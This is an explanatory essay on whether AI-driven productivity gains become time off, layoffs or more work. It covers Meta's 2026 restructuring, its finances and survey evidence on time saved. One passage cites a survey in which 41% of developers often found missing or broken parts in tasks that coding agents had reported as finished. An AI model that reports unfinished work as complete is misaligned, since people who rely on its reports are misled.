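The economist Alex Tabarrok told Lichtenberg (2026), in *You’re looking at the AI revolution all wrong, top economist says*, that people who imagine less work tend to think of unemployment first, though it could also mean a shorter week or a longer retirement. If an economy needs 40% less labour, it can employ 60% of its workers for five days a week and leave the rest without jobs, or get the same total hours by employing everyone for three days.

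Keynes assumed that work would shrink evenly. Friedman contrasts him with the economist James Meade, who predicted in 1965 that automated industries would employ only a small share of the population and that the rest would have to take badly paid service jobs. Schor wants shorter hours to prevent that. She points out that annual working hours in rich countries fell from about 3,000 in 1870 to 2,000 in 1970. If they had stayed at 3,000, a third fewer people could have done the same total work.

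Many economists object that the amount of work to share is not fixed. When costs fall, customers buy more, and firms hire people for new kinds of jobs. A shorter week at unchanged pay also raises the cost of an hour's labour, so a firm that cannot raise its productivity may employ fewer people. Schor replies that new jobs have not kept pace. She cites research by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo, who found that automation destroyed and created work at roughly equal rates for four decades after 1947, but has destroyed more than it created since 1987. Their finding weakens the assumption that new work will always appear in time, but it does not show that shorter hours would save the old jobs.

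Employers also have a reason to prefer long hours to extra staff. Meeropol, an economist who supports the four-day week, explains that each new hire adds the cost of health insurance and other benefits. Sanders's bill would weaken this incentive. If four people each drop from 40 hours to 32, they leave 32 hours uncovered. Covering those hours at overtime rates would cost 1.5 times a worker's pay, while a fifth employee would cost one worker's pay plus benefits and training. Hiring is cheaper as long as benefits and training cost less than half a worker's pay. Hiring might suit an assembly line better than a small team of specialists, where the fifth person would be hard to find and would need months to learn the job.

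Meta could also have used work-sharing instead of layoffs. Giving every employee about 23 more days off a year would have cut as many hours as laying off a tenth of the workforce, but it would have saved the same wages only if everyone also took a tenth less pay. Sanders's bill would forbid employers to cut pay in return for its shorter week, which would protect workers' incomes but rule out the form of work-sharing that costs employers least.

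### Statutes, contracts and grants

American workers struck for an eight-hour day in the late 1800s. Ford gave its factory workers a five-day, 40-hour week in 1926, and Congress set a national standard in 1938, starting at 44 hours and reaching 40 in 1940. Jacobin's *It's Well Past Time for a Four-Day Workweek* (2026) credits the eight-hour day to labour struggle, not enlightened employers. Ford's example complicates this a little, since the company acted twelve years before Congress, though it could shorten the week only for its own workers.

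Later technology brought no comparable cut. Fortune (2026) argues that the personal computer and the internet carried office work into people's evenings and weekends.

Federal law in the United States does not guarantee workers any vacation, and the Fair Labor Standards Act does not require employers to pay for vacation or public holidays. Americans who want guaranteed vacation therefore usually need a contract that provides it. The European Union's 2003 Working Time Directive entitles every worker to at least four weeks of paid leave a year, and employers may not pay workers to give up that leave while they remain in the job.

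Unions have negotiated some of these guarantees. Tech workers at Kickstarter, a website for funding creative projects, won a 32-hour week in 2021. Their contract, as quoted by Labor Notes, provides full pay for 80% of the time, on the premise that staff still achieve "100 percent productivity", that is, unchanged output. In 2025 the workers went on strike for 42 days to defend the arrangement.

Reddy also cites West Coast dockworkers, who went from 40 hours a week to 35 in 1960, when container shipping was changing the ports, and employees of San Juan County, Washington, who got a shorter week when the county said it could not afford large raises. However, workers at the big three American carmakers struck for a 32-hour week and did not get one, and the New York Times Tech Guild did not get one either.

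Employers can grant time off without a law or a union. *The Four-Day Workweek* describes how Andrew Barnes offered staff at his New Zealand finance company, Perpetual Guardian, a 32-hour week at full pay in 2018 if they got as much done as before, which they did. Axios spoke to the head of a software start-up who had made the same change because of AI. The employer loses little from such an arrangement if output holds, but one that depends only on the employer's word can end when business slows or a new manager arrives.

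Management could add or take away Meta Days unless a contract said otherwise. Meta's four weeks of paid vacation equal the European minimum, and no federal law in the United States requires them, so three more days would exceed the legal minimum on both continents. Kickstarter's workers won their shorter week in 2021, when employers were competing hard for staff, and when that competition eased they had an agreement to strike over. Meta's employees got their days off in the same period and lost them after 2022. As far as is publicly known, its American engineers have no union contract.

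## The case for fewer staff and lower costs

A company whose staff become more productive can also keep its output the same, employ fewer people, and invest the wages it saves or pay them out to shareholders. This makes most sense where extra output has no buyer. For example, a payroll department that can process everyone's pay in half the time has no additional pay to process. Meta considered large staff cuts in 2026 and made some of them about six weeks before Bosworth's exchange with the employee.

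### Why a company might want smaller teams

People on large teams spend much of their time keeping each other informed. A team of 15 contains 105 pairs of people who might need to talk, compared with six in a team of four. Gergely Orosz criticizes Meta's plans in *The Pulse*, an issue of his Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, but accepts that a small team can communicate more easily and decide faster. He thinks small teams work best when everyone is very senior and knows the product well.

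Fortune reported in March 2026 that Zuckerberg has suggested AI tools could let smaller teams do work that once took many more people. Orosz suspects that Zuckerberg also fears a start-up could do to Meta what Facebook did to Myspace, the leading social network of 2008. Myspace had twice as many employees as Facebook and lost most of its users within three years. One of its founders later blamed the company for trying to "create every feature in the world", a criticism similar to Bosworth's 2023 complaint about clutter. Orosz points out that Anthropic, which makes Claude, has about a twentieth of Meta's workforce.

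Spending less on salaries would also leave Meta more cash for data centres, which it expects to bring in more revenue. Shareholders have a claim on the savings because they receive only what is left after the company has paid its staff, suppliers, lenders and taxes. They lose money when a product fails, so they can argue that they should gain when costs fall. Many of Meta's employees are shareholders too. The company's share-based pay came to $7.7 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to Meta's second-quarter results (2026).

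So far Meta has put its cash into investment. It spent $22.9 billion buying back shares in the first half of 2025 and nothing in the first half of 2026, although it continued to pay a dividend.

Cutting staff can be consistent with Bosworth's answer to the employee, although the two seem to conflict. If saved hours are so valuable for making new products, the hours of the people Meta had just laid off should also have been worth keeping. But an extra hour from a salaried employee costs the company nothing, while keeping another employee costs a full salary. Meta's executives could therefore want more work from everyone who stayed and still think that the money for some salaries would earn more if spent on data centres.

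### Project OT

Meta planned much deeper cuts than it made. The Next Web's *Meta planned to cut some teams by 60%* summarises an investigation by Katie Paul of Reuters, who used scores of internal documents, posts and recordings and interviewed more than 20 people with knowledge of the company. Zuckerberg and his senior staff devised the plan, which they called Project OT (short for Organization Transformation), at his compound in Hawaii in January 2026. Under the plan, AI agents would take over much of the daily work of thousands of employees, and small "talent-dense" groups would supervise the agents.

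According to Orosz, an internal presentation showed teams of three to five people doing what teams of 10 to 20 had done. Engadget's *Meta reportedly abandoned an AI-focused restructuring plan* describes a plan in which engineers, designers and product managers would increasingly become general-purpose "builders" and Meta would have fewer layers of middle management.

Meta executives considered shrinking some teams by as much as 60%, including vacancies the company would close and people it would push out as low performers. To maintain its output after a 60% cut, a team would need each remaining person to produce 2.5 times as much, a productivity gain of 150%. For the whole company, one human resources executive expected a reduction at least as large as the 2023 cuts, which Engadget puts at 25% of the workforce. Maintaining output after a 25% cut would require a productivity gain of 33%.

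Meta scheduled one round of layoffs for May and another for November. On the night of 19 May, hours before the first round, Zuckerberg called off planning for the second. Reuters did not find out why, according to Engadget. People Matters says his decision followed growing evidence that Meta's AI systems were not delivering the expected gains. Politis' *Inside Meta's Failed Plan to Replace Staff with AI* adds that employees were in open revolt and some investors doubted the returns on AI spending. Any of these could have changed his mind, but only the timing connects them to the decision.

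Meta confirmed that Project OT existed. It told Reuters that the larger cuts were options it had explored and that the 60% figure applied to selected teams, People Matters reports. Outlook Business quotes Meta describing the project as scenario planning, after which thousands of employees moved to new teams working on AI. But Meta also described a year-long effort that included reducing costs, according to Arise News, so it wanted to save money even if it may not have settled on the size of the cuts.

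### What a team loses when it shrinks

Orosz thinks such a plan would have damaged Meta's engineering. When experienced people leave, the company loses their knowledge of how a product works and why earlier engineers built it that way. Those who remain have fewer colleagues to learn from. They also have less slack, meaning time to work on new ideas when nothing urgent needs fixing. A company that wants more new products has a reason to protect that time.

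Small teams also struggle to cover for absences. Suppose each person is away one working day in ten, and that absences are independent. A team of four will have at least two people, half the team, missing on about 5% of days, or 13 working days a year. A team of 15 would have at least half its people missing on the same day less than once in a century. Real absences cluster around school holidays and winter flu, so both teams would be this short-staffed somewhat more often.

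Someone must also be on call to respond when a system fails. Orosz says a healthy rota needs at least six engineers. If they take weekly turns, each is on call for just under nine weeks a year in a team of six, and 13 weeks in a team of four. Shrinking teams therefore makes days off harder to grant, because fewer colleagues share the work of anyone who is away.

Managers can ease some of these problems. Two small teams can share an on-call rota, departing staff can write down what they know, and AI agents may be able to explain unfamiliar code. Start-ups also manage with tiny teams, but Orosz points out that they grew slowly and never went through mass layoffs. Their engineers usually built the product they maintain, whereas at Meta a few people would have inherited systems that much larger teams had built.

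Orosz reports that some of Meta's teams shrank by 30% to 40% and had trouble keeping up with their work. He also mentions several embarrassing failures at the company in the same period. In one, anyone could take over an Instagram account by asking an AI bot to replace the owner's email address. His account of the teams is based on conversations with people who worked there, so it is useful but hard to generalise from. The Instagram failure is weaker evidence, since a larger team might have released the same faulty bot.

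### The May layoffs and the transfers to Applied AI

Meta laid off about 8,000 people on 20 May and cancelled 6,000 vacancies. In January, it had begun cutting more than 1,000 jobs in Reality Labs, its virtual reality division. Bosworth announced those cuts in an internal post, as Bloomberg's *Meta Begins Job Cuts as It Shifts From Metaverse to AI Devices* (2026) reported.

Meta's workforce shrank by more than the May layoffs. The company had 78,865 employees at the end of 2025, according to its full-year results (2026), and 75,472 at the end of June. The June figure still included the roughly 8,000 people it was laying off. Without them, Meta had about 67,500 employees, 14% fewer than in December.

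In March Meta also formed a unit called Applied AI and moved about 6,500 engineers and product managers into it, many with little say, IBTimes UK reports. Reuters reports that Meta reassigned roughly 7,000 people to AI-focused teams in May, probably including many of the same employees. Orosz says the transferred engineers did data labelling and other work to train AI models. Their old teams shrank as they would have after layoffs, but Meta still paid their salaries.

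Wired spoke to more than a dozen current and former employees. One called Applied AI "a gulag", and another, at Instagram, said that "everyone is unhappy" except the executives. Several hoped to be laid off so that they could collect 16 weeks' pay and 18 months of health cover. These employees may have been unhappier than most, but Bosworth gave a similar assessment on 2 June, even though as an executive he had reason to make morale sound better than it was. He told staff that morale was perhaps not at its worst in 20 years but was "definitely up there", and compared the mood to the aftermath of the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy had obtained data on millions of Facebook users.

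Bosworth also wrote in a memo that the leadership had done "an atrocious job explaining the vision" and had undermined employees' trust in their own expertise and prospects. He promised to limit managers to about 20 direct reports and to move people between teams less often. Meta had forced some staff into its Applied AI unit, and the unit's head told them they could apply for other jobs at the company.

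The unit was still changing in September. dpa-AFX's *Meta Asks Some AI Employees To Become Managers Again In New Reorganization* (2026) reported that Applied AI had asked some former managers to return to management. Meta had wanted fewer managers, but the request suggests that at least part of the unit had ended up with too few.

### Agents that did not speed up as expected

Zuckerberg told staff on 2 July that progress on AI agents over the previous four months or more "hasn't really accelerated in the way that we expected", according to a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, *Meta's Zuckerberg says AI agent tech progressing slower than expected*. He said that Meta's bets on its new structure "haven't come to fruition yet", that the reorganisation had been less "clean" than it could have been, and that executives had misjudged its timing. When they began planning it, they were "super optimistic"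 about tools such as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent.

Zuckerberg said that agents had improved more slowly than a plan made in January assumed, not that they had failed or stopped improving. He expected larger benefits within three to six months, between early October and early January. Wheatley (2026), in *Mark Zuckerberg says Meta's agentic AI efforts aren't progressing as fast*, noted that the shopping agents Zuckerberg had told investors about in January had not yet appeared on Facebook or Instagram.

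By 21 October Zuckerberg sounded more confident, saying in Meta's third-quarter results (2026) that the company's investments were paying off and that it was "seeing velocity across the board". Meta had by then launched Muse, its personal agent, and Muse Wonder, which it calls its first frontier model (one that competes with the most capable models available). These are real advances since July, but they do not show whether a team of four at Meta can now do the work of 15. Zuckerberg gave no figure for "velocity".

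### Meta's accounts

Meta was very profitable when it made the cuts. Its first-quarter results (2026) show revenue up 33% from a year earlier. But its free cash flow changed over the following months. Free cash flow is the cash from operations left after capital expenditure, which is mostly spending on servers, data centres and networks. The figures below are in billions of dollars, and the first-quarter amounts for both measures are Meta's half-year totals minus the second quarter.

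| 2026 | First quarter | Second quarter | Third quarter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 56.3 | 60.8 | 64.6 |
| Operating income | 22.9 | 18.8 | 13.0 |
| Capital expenditure | 19.8 | 31.1 | 34.9 |
| Free cash flow | 12.4 | 0.8 | −2.1 |

Legal costs account for most of the fall in operating income. The second quarter included $2.4 billion in legal charges and $1.18 billion in severance pay for the May layoffs. Meta's chief financial officer told investors that without those two items, operating income would have risen 9% from a year earlier. The third quarter included a $9.89 billion charge for a settlement with American states over teenagers' mental health, according to Xinhua's *Meta's Q3 revenue rises 26 pct, operating profit falls 37 pct* (2026). Without that charge, operating income would have been about $22.9 billion, 11% more than a year earlier.

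Press reports give very different figures for Meta's AI spending because they describe different things. The figure of $72.2 billion is what Meta spent on capital expenditure in the whole of 2025. The larger figures are forecasts for 2026, which Meta revised during the year:

- $115 billion to $135 billion at first
- $125 billion to $145 billion in April
- $130 billion to $145 billion in July
- $135 billion to $145 billion in October

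The $34.9 billion in *Meta’s revenue surges 26% to $64.6 billion* (Gerut, 2026) covers only the third quarter. Meta spent $85.8 billion in the first nine months of 2026, more than in all of 2025. To meet its forecast, it would have to spend another $49 billion to $59 billion by the end of December. Reports often call all of this AI spending, although some of the equipment also runs Meta's existing apps.

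The layoffs can pay for only a small part of this. Median pay at Meta in 2025 was $388,200, including shares. At that rate, 8,000 employees cost about $3.1 billion a year, so the savings would cover the severance payments in under five months. But capital expenditure is set to rise by at least $63 billion in 2026, about 20 times the annual savings from the layoffs. Even laying off a quarter of the workforce would have saved less than $8 billion a year.

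The saving looks larger when compared with Meta's free cash flow. It is about $780 million a quarter, roughly equal to free cash flow in the second quarter, although the cash saving is smaller because Meta pays part of its salaries in shares. Meta could also get money in other ways. It borrowed $24.9 billion in the second quarter, held $90.3 billion in cash and securities at the end of June, and plans to create a new class of non-voting shares in January 2027.

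By the same estimate of pay, three extra days off for the remaining 67,500 employees would cost Meta about $350 million a year in lost working time. Meta would pay the same salaries either way, so refusing the days off does not free any cash for data centres.

### Did AI cause the layoffs?

Meta cut jobs while its staff were adopting AI, but this does not show that AI had made those jobs unnecessary. The company also needed money for AI infrastructure, which would have been a reason to cut costs even if its AI tools had saved staff no time.

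As early as March, Reuters reported that Meta was planning layoffs both to offset its spending on infrastructure and to prepare for AI agents to automate more of its work, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta could layoff 20% of its staff* (2026). Meta had already told investors that infrastructure would account for most of the growth in its expenses that year. The small saving from the layoffs suggests that infrastructure spending was not the only motive, but companies under pressure often cut wherever they can, and investors may welcome a sign that management is controlling costs.

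AI could have led to the layoffs either because agents were already doing the work or because executives expected them to do it soon. Project OT is good evidence of that expectation. Zuckerberg's admission in July is evidence that the gains had fallen short of it when the layoffs took place. Arise News also reports that internal data showed agents missing the expected productivity gains. Smaller gains might still have been enough for some of the cuts, since a 10% reduction in staff requires a gain of only 11%, far below the 150% that the most ambitious teams would have needed.

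Meta has also made large cuts without today's AI tools. It laid off about 11,000 people in late 2022 and another 10,000 in 2023, then hired back to its 2022 headcount by 2025, according to Orosz. Some of the 2026 layoffs may have corrected that hiring. Meta was also changing whom it employed. Its chief financial officer said pay costs had grown because of technical hires over the past year, particularly AI specialists.

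The 26% rise in third-quarter revenue is also inconclusive. It shows that Meta could grow with fewer people, at least for a few months, but demand for advertising and earlier improvements to its apps could explain that growth without agents. A better test would compare similar teams that lost the same share of their staff, some with capable agents and some without, and measure how much useful work each did afterwards. Meta has not published such a comparison.

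### Asking for time off after layoffs

An employee's bargaining power depends on how easily the company could replace them and how easily they could find a job as good. Layoffs put thousands of people with similar skills on the job market and make the remaining employees more afraid of losing their jobs. Zuckerberg told staff in May that he did not expect more companywide layoffs in 2026, but he made no such forecast for 2027. Some employees doubted even the 2026 forecast, which gave Bosworth's career advice more force.

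The people Meta most needs may gain bargaining power instead. An engineer who is one of four people able to maintain a system is harder to replace than one of 15. Orosz reports that the May layoffs and forced transfers set off a wave of resignations, and that Meta's key engineers can expect offers from AI companies and other large technology firms. These engineers could ask privately for more leave with some hope of getting it, though most of their colleagues could not. Meta could agree to a few such requests without giving everyone Meta Days.

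Employees did win some changes by acting together. When Meta introduced its keystroke-tracking software in April, Bosworth said there was no way to opt out. More than 1,500 people signed a petition against it. Meta later let employees pause the recording for 30 minutes at a time, then stopped the programme in June while it investigated a data security problem. In July Bosworth said that if the tracking returned, it would be opt-in. The security problem may have influenced Meta more than the petition did. Neither these changes nor the restored perks reduced anyone's working hours.

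Asking for extra days off because AI saves time is also risky, because managers who want smaller teams could treat the spare time as a reason to cut a job. Staff who expect this will keep quiet about the hours they save, leaving the company with less reliable information about where its tools work. Meta could get franker answers by promising that nobody would lose a job for reporting saved time, but the promise would have to last well beyond the end of the year for employees to rely on it.

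## How much time does AI save, and where does it go?

Bosworth wants saved hours to go into products, Sanders and Schor want them to become time off, and the executives behind Project OT expected them to make thousands of jobs unnecessary. Each plan depends on AI freeing a meaningful part of the working week. Saving a lot of time on one task does not guarantee that, because most jobs consist of many tasks and AI speeds up only some of them.

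### From a faster task to a freer week

Suppose a programmer spends 30% of a 40-hour week, or 12 hours, writing code, and AI halves that time. The programmer saves six hours, which is only 15% of the week. If instructing the AI and checking its output takes two hours, the saving falls to four hours, or 10%. In general, if a task takes up a share s of the week and AI cuts the time it takes by a fraction r, the share of the week saved is s × r − c, where c is the share spent instructing, checking and correcting the AI.

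For many programmers, 30% is too high. In *Time Warp* (2025), a survey of developers at Microsoft, coding took only about 11% of the working week. Meetings and other communication took 12%, debugging 9%, designing new systems 6% and reviewing code 5%, and many smaller activities filled the rest. Halving these developers' coding time would save them 5.5% of the week, or 2.2 hours. Even an AI that wrote all their code instantly would save only 4.4 hours. AI would have to cut the time they spend on coding, debugging and code review by 80% to free a fifth of the week, enough for a four-day week.

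The result depends on what counts as coding. *Knowledge Activation* (2026), a paper on AI agents in software development, cites research in which 78 professionals spent about 58% of their working time understanding programs. An agent that explains unfamiliar code could save some of that time too. Saving a quarter of it would free about 14.5% of the week, much more than Microsoft's developers would gain by halving the time they spent writing code.

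### What workers say they save

In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, Bick, Blandin and Deming track the share of all American working hours that AI saves. Every quarter they ask people who used generative AI for their job in the past week how many more hours they would have needed to do the same work without it. They count everyone else as saving nothing. By this measure, AI saved 1.4% of working hours at the end of 2024 and 2.2% in the second quarter of 2026.

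By then 39.2% of employed adults had used AI for work in the past week, according to *Does generative AI save time at work?*, a post on the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's FRED Blog. If these users work average hours, the average user saves about 5.5% of their work time, or 2.2 hours in a 40-hour week. The same three economists put the figure at 5.4% in *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). The average user's saving has barely changed, so the national saving has grown mainly because more people use AI.

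That is surprising, given how much the tools improved in between. Later adopters may have jobs less suited to AI, which would lower the average. The survey's highest answer is also only "more than 4 additional hours", so someone who saves 15 hours a week with agents gives the same answer as someone who saves five.

Surveys in two other countries found somewhat smaller savings with earlier tools. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) uses survey answers from about 25,000 Danish workers in late 2024. They worked in 11 occupations, including accounting, teaching and software development, in which chatbots can help with some of the work. Those who had used a chatbot at work saved an average of 3% of their hours. The average was 0.7% for teachers, 5.6% for software developers and 6.1% for marketing staff.

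Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, surveyed 5,512 South Korean workers in May and June 2025 for the country's central bank. Those who had used AI in the past week reported that it cut their working time by 3.8% on average. About half saved almost nothing, while a small group saved more than 20%.

Programmers who use agents report much more. *The AI Era's Lines of Code?* (Agarwal, Lvova and colleagues, 2026) analyses a mid-2026 survey of staff at JetBrains, which makes programming software. In 91% of the 167 evaluations that covered the past week's use of coding agents, technical staff said the agent had saved them time. The median saving was 10 hours, and the middle half of the answers ran from 5 to 20. Someone who saved 10 hours while working 40 did what would otherwise have taken 50, which is the 25% productivity gain that a four-day week requires.

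Ten hours is more than twice the time that the developers in *Time Warp* spent writing code, but JetBrains staff also used the agents to analyse data, brainstorm, research topics and plan their work. Those who used an agent only for coding reported a median saving of three hours, compared with 10 for those who used it for at least two other kinds of activity. JetBrains sells AI coding tools, so its staff may be unusually keen or skilled users, and only 16% of them took the survey. But they are more like Meta's engineers than the average American or Danish worker is.

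The last column of the table below uses the earlier formula for time off, with 227 working days a year. It treats each saving as a rise in output per hour and assumes a 40-hour week where the source gives the saving only in hours. The JetBrains figure is a median, and the others are means.

| Source | Users | Reported saving | Equivalent days a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humlum and Vestergaard | Danish chatbot users, late 2024 | 3% | 7 |
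| Suh and Oh | South Korean AI users, mid-2025 | 3.8% | 8 |
| Bick and colleagues | American AI users, spring 2026 | 5.5% | 12 |
| *Knowledge Activation* | Developers, 2026 | 2.6 hours a week | 14 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | JetBrains staff using agents, mid-2026 | 10 hours a week | 45 |

The smallest saving in the table is more than twice the three days used earlier to illustrate Meta Days. Meta could therefore have restored the days without losing output, if people estimated their savings correctly and the company could turn scattered minutes into whole days off.

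### Why the estimates may be too high

People who report how much time AI saved them have to guess how long the work would have taken without it, and they can guess badly. In a randomised trial published in 2025 by Joel Becker and colleagues, experienced programmers took 19% longer with AI tools but believed they had been faster. Agarwal and colleagues cite it as an example of how reported and measured time can differ. The trial used tools from early 2025, so the 19% figure is weak evidence about current agents, but people answering surveys today could make the same mistake as the programmers.

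People may also report saving time they would never have spent. Some JetBrains staff described work they did only because they had an agent. A quarter of these descriptions were of tasks they would otherwise have put off or passed to someone else. One respondent mentioned a problem that "would otherwise take weeks so we would never have picked it up". A programmer who solves such a problem in a day with an agent can truthfully report saving weeks. The solution may well be worth a day's work, but the programmer has a day less for everything else.

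Checking AI output takes up some of the rest. In *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), 83% of developers said coding agents reduced their workload. But 41% often found missing or broken parts in tasks that an agent had reported as finished, and 39% often got output that looked right but was wrong. At JetBrains, staff who explained how they had lost time most often complained of wrong or poor output.

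AI use also takes up some of colleagues' time. Of the JetBrains employees who answered a question about it, 55% had handled material from colleagues that they suspected AI had generated, which took a mean of 1.6 hours a week. Team leads had to do so more often than other staff. A separate survey question covered this time, and the question about hours saved covered only the respondent's own tool. A programmer who saves an hour by sending a colleague a long, unedited AI summary would therefore report the full hour, without subtracting the colleague's reading time.

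Activity logs can correct some errors of memory, but they don't necessarily measure hours. In *Evolving with AI* (2026), 56.5% of programmers said AI had reduced their coding time, and 14.5% said it had increased it. In the logs, the number of characters typed grew by 587 a month for AI users, compared with 75 for non-users. People can type more in less time, so the logs are consistent with the survey but give it little support.

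### Email time in a randomised trial

An experiment can avoid much of this guesswork. Between September 2023 and October 2024, Microsoft ran one with 66 large firms and 7,137 of their workers, described in *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI* (Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025). The firms gave half of the workers, chosen at random, an AI assistant called Copilot inside their usual programs for email, documents and meetings. Microsoft's software recorded what people did in those programs for at least several months.

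Workers who received Copilot spent 1.3 hours less on email each week. For those who used it in at least half of the weeks, the estimated reduction was 3.6 hours, from an average of 11.7. They still replied to about as many email conversations as before. Workers were chosen at random to receive Copilot, so the difference is unlikely to reflect more efficient people choosing to use it.

The 3.6-hour figure may still overstate the saving. The software counted gaps of up to 15 minutes between opening emails as email time, so someone who opens an email every 10 minutes all morning appears to spend the whole morning on email. Copilot users also grouped their email into fewer sessions, which could reduce the recorded time even if they read no faster. *Early Impacts of M365 Copilot* (2025), a companion report on the experiment, reports a saving of half an hour a week on reading email alone. Microsoft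 sells Copilot and employs most of the researchers, although the random assignment limits how far that could bias the result.

Time in meetings did not change on average. In the companion report, as many firms had significant increases in meeting time as had significant decreases. Workers can change how they handle email on their own, but they need colleagues' agreement to shorten a meeting. This may partly explain why savings on single tasks are often larger than savings over a week.

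Copilot users gained about four hours a week of email-free time during the working day, counting only stretches of at least 30 minutes. They did not write significantly more documents, and Dillon and colleagues could not see what else they did with the time. The experiment is good evidence that an AI assistant reduced the time spent on one task in 2023 and 2024, but it does not show whether anyone went home earlier, because it did not measure total working hours.

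### More tasks or longer breaks

When a task takes less time, people may work shorter hours, do more tasks in the same hours, or work longer hours. Longer hours can result from the substitution effect, because when people are more productive, taking an hour off means giving up more output. Studies of AI often use "saved time" for all three cases, although only shorter hours give people time off.

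The Danish data are the most useful here because Humlum and Vestergaard linked their survey to official monthly records of hours and pay. They compared chatbot users with similar workers who did not use them, before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By December 2024, they detected no difference in how the two groups' hours had changed, and their estimates ruled out an average effect of more than 2%. The same was true of people who used chatbots daily or said they saved more than an hour a day.

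The survey suggests why. Among users who saved time, 85% spent some of it on other tasks and 29% on more of the same task. Only 7% took longer or extra breaks, and 6% had more leisure time. People could choose several answers, so these figures are not shares of the hours saved. Software developers answered much like everyone else.

A small reduction in hours would have been hard to detect in the records. If 6% of users had taken all the time they saved as time off, and they had saved the average 3%, the average user's hours would have fallen by less than 0.2%. The records rule out a large reduction, but the survey is better evidence about small ones.

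Danish users' pay grew no faster than that of comparable non-users, and 97.7% said chatbots had not affected it. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some users may have accepted this because chatbots made their work easier or more engaging.

In South Korea, by contrast, Suh and Oh concluded that workers had taken most of the gain from AI as "on-the-job leisure", meaning an easier pace or longer pauses without leaving early. They asked workers how many of their hours at work they spent working, excluding breaks and idle time, and how AI had changed the time they spent on each task and the amount they produced. People who saved more time did not report a larger increase in output. The correlation was 0.008, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one.

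Their figures support a weaker conclusion. The share of time at work that AI users spent on such leisure rose by 1.3 percentage points, well under half of what a 3.8% cut in working time would suggest. A correlation near zero also does not mean that output stayed the same, because everyone could have produced more regardless of how much time they saved. People also find it hard to estimate their own output on a scale where 100 is the level before AI, and random errors in those estimates would hide a real relationship.

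The two countries' results may be closer than they look. A Dane who saves 20 minutes, answers a few messages and then takes a coffee break might report only the messages. Some people may also be reluctant to say in a survey that they use saved time for breaks, even when promised confidentiality. Suh and Oh inferred leisure from answers about hours, so they didn't have to ask people to admit to it. But the difference may also be real, because they covered the whole workforce, while the Danish survey covered only occupations where chatbots are most useful and where there may be more work waiting.

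Extra pauses at work have some value. South Koreans who saved more time reported a greater rise in job satisfaction, even after accounting for changes in their output. But employees who have a slower afternoon at work still can't spend it with a sick parent, so leisure at work is a poor substitute for what the Meta employee asked for.

### New work that AI creates

Some of the tasks that fill saved time exist only because of AI. In Danish workplaces that did nothing to promote chatbots, 8% of users had taken on new tasks because of them. Where employers encouraged chatbot use or provided tools or training, the figure was about 17%. Reviewing AI output and ensuring that AI use met ethical and legal standards made up 35% of the new AI-related tasks, and fitting AI into existing work made up another 26%. The rest mostly involved using AI to produce ideas, drafts or analysis.

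AI also created work for people who did not use chatbots. Among teachers who had never used a chatbot, one in ten reported extra tasks because of AI, mainly monitoring and responding to pupils' use of it. Surveys that measure only users' time savings would miss this work.

JetBrains staff also spent much of their time with agents on work that had no immediate result. When asked what kind of value the past week's tasks had created, 59% chose "experiments and learning that have not yet brought tangible value". Such work may prove useful later, and a company that has just adopted a tool should expect a lot of it. Until then, it takes up hours that staff might otherwise spend on a product or take off.

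### Fuller working days

Work intensification means doing more tasks, working faster or taking fewer pauses within the working day. It can make a day more tiring even when employees leave at the usual time. Records of hours don't show it, so researchers have to ask people about their day or watch them work.

Xingqi Maggie Ye, a doctoral student at the University of California, Berkeley, spent eight months observing an American technology company with 200 employees. She attended meetings, watched how people used AI and conducted more than 40 interviews. She and Aruna Ranganathan published their findings in *Harvard Business Review* in 2026. Ye told Laura Counts, of Berkeley's business school, that AI had intensified work at the company. People took on tasks that someone else would once have done or that nobody would have tried. They sent instructions to AI during lunch, before meetings and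 in the evening. They also worked on several tasks at once, and some ran multiple agents in the background while they reviewed code or sat in meetings.

Employees often took on the extra work without a manager asking. They described excitement and momentum while using the tools, but looking back on their work as a whole, some felt busier, more stretched or less able to switch off. Ye worries that managers will come to expect the higher output, turning voluntary effort into the norm. Constant switching between tasks could then impair judgement and cause more mistakes.

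Through long observation, researchers can notice things people would not think to mention in a survey, such as a prompt sent from the lunch table. Ye and Ranganathan's study shows how AI can intensify work, but not how often it does. The company may be unusual, and there was no similar company without AI to compare it with. They also did not measure hours worked or whether people made more mistakes.

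Of the technical staff who evaluated AI agents at JetBrains, 51% said the agents reduced the mental load of their work, while 31% said they increased it. One respondent wrote, "I do more, but my brain gets much more tired." Answers about mental load were almost unrelated to the number of hours people said they had saved, so employers cannot assume that the staff who save the most time feel the most rested.

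### Evidence of longer hours

Wei Jiang, a finance professor at Emory University, began to study the subject after ChatGPT left her with more work to catch up on, according to Emory Business' *artificial intelligence and the extended workday* (2025). *AI and the Extended Workday* (Jiang, Park and colleagues, 2025) used the American Time Use Survey, in which people report how they spent a day. It found that people in occupations with greater exposure to AI, meaning that AI is more relevant to their work, had longer working days and less leisure. They mostly lost time spent socialising, while their screen time stayed about the same.

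Jiang and colleagues suggest that hours rose because AI can make an hour of work more valuable, which gives people a reason to work more, and because it can help employers monitor effort. The increase was larger where workers had little bargaining power and where competition meant that the gains went to customers or firms.

The diaries cover 2004 to 2023, so they include only about a year after ChatGPT's release and predate today's agents. They also do not follow the same person before and after starting to use AI, so the comparison is between people in more and less exposed occupations, whether or not any of them used it. If demand for lawyers rose for reasons unrelated to AI while demand for cooks did not, lawyers' longer days could look like an effect of AI. Comparing changes over time helps account for lasting differences between occupations, but not for other changes in the same years.

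The Danish records suggest the opposite, although both results could be right. Collective agreements cover roughly nine in ten workers in the occupations Humlum and Vestergaard studied. If AI lengthens the working day mainly where workers have little bargaining power, it would probably do so less in Denmark than in the United States.

More recently, *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) followed developers who used AI agents at one company, which had set a target of doubling the number of pull requests, or proposed code changes, that its engineers completed. Between early 2025 and April 2026, the average developer's days with recorded activity in the company's systems rose from 14.1 to 15.2 a month, and active weekend days rose from 0.3 to 0.6 a month. The share of activity far outside a developer's normal hours rose from 7% to 11%. After developers adopted AI, the time between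 their first and last recorded activity of the day grew by about 40 minutes, or about 20 minutes when the researchers compared them with colleagues in the same month.

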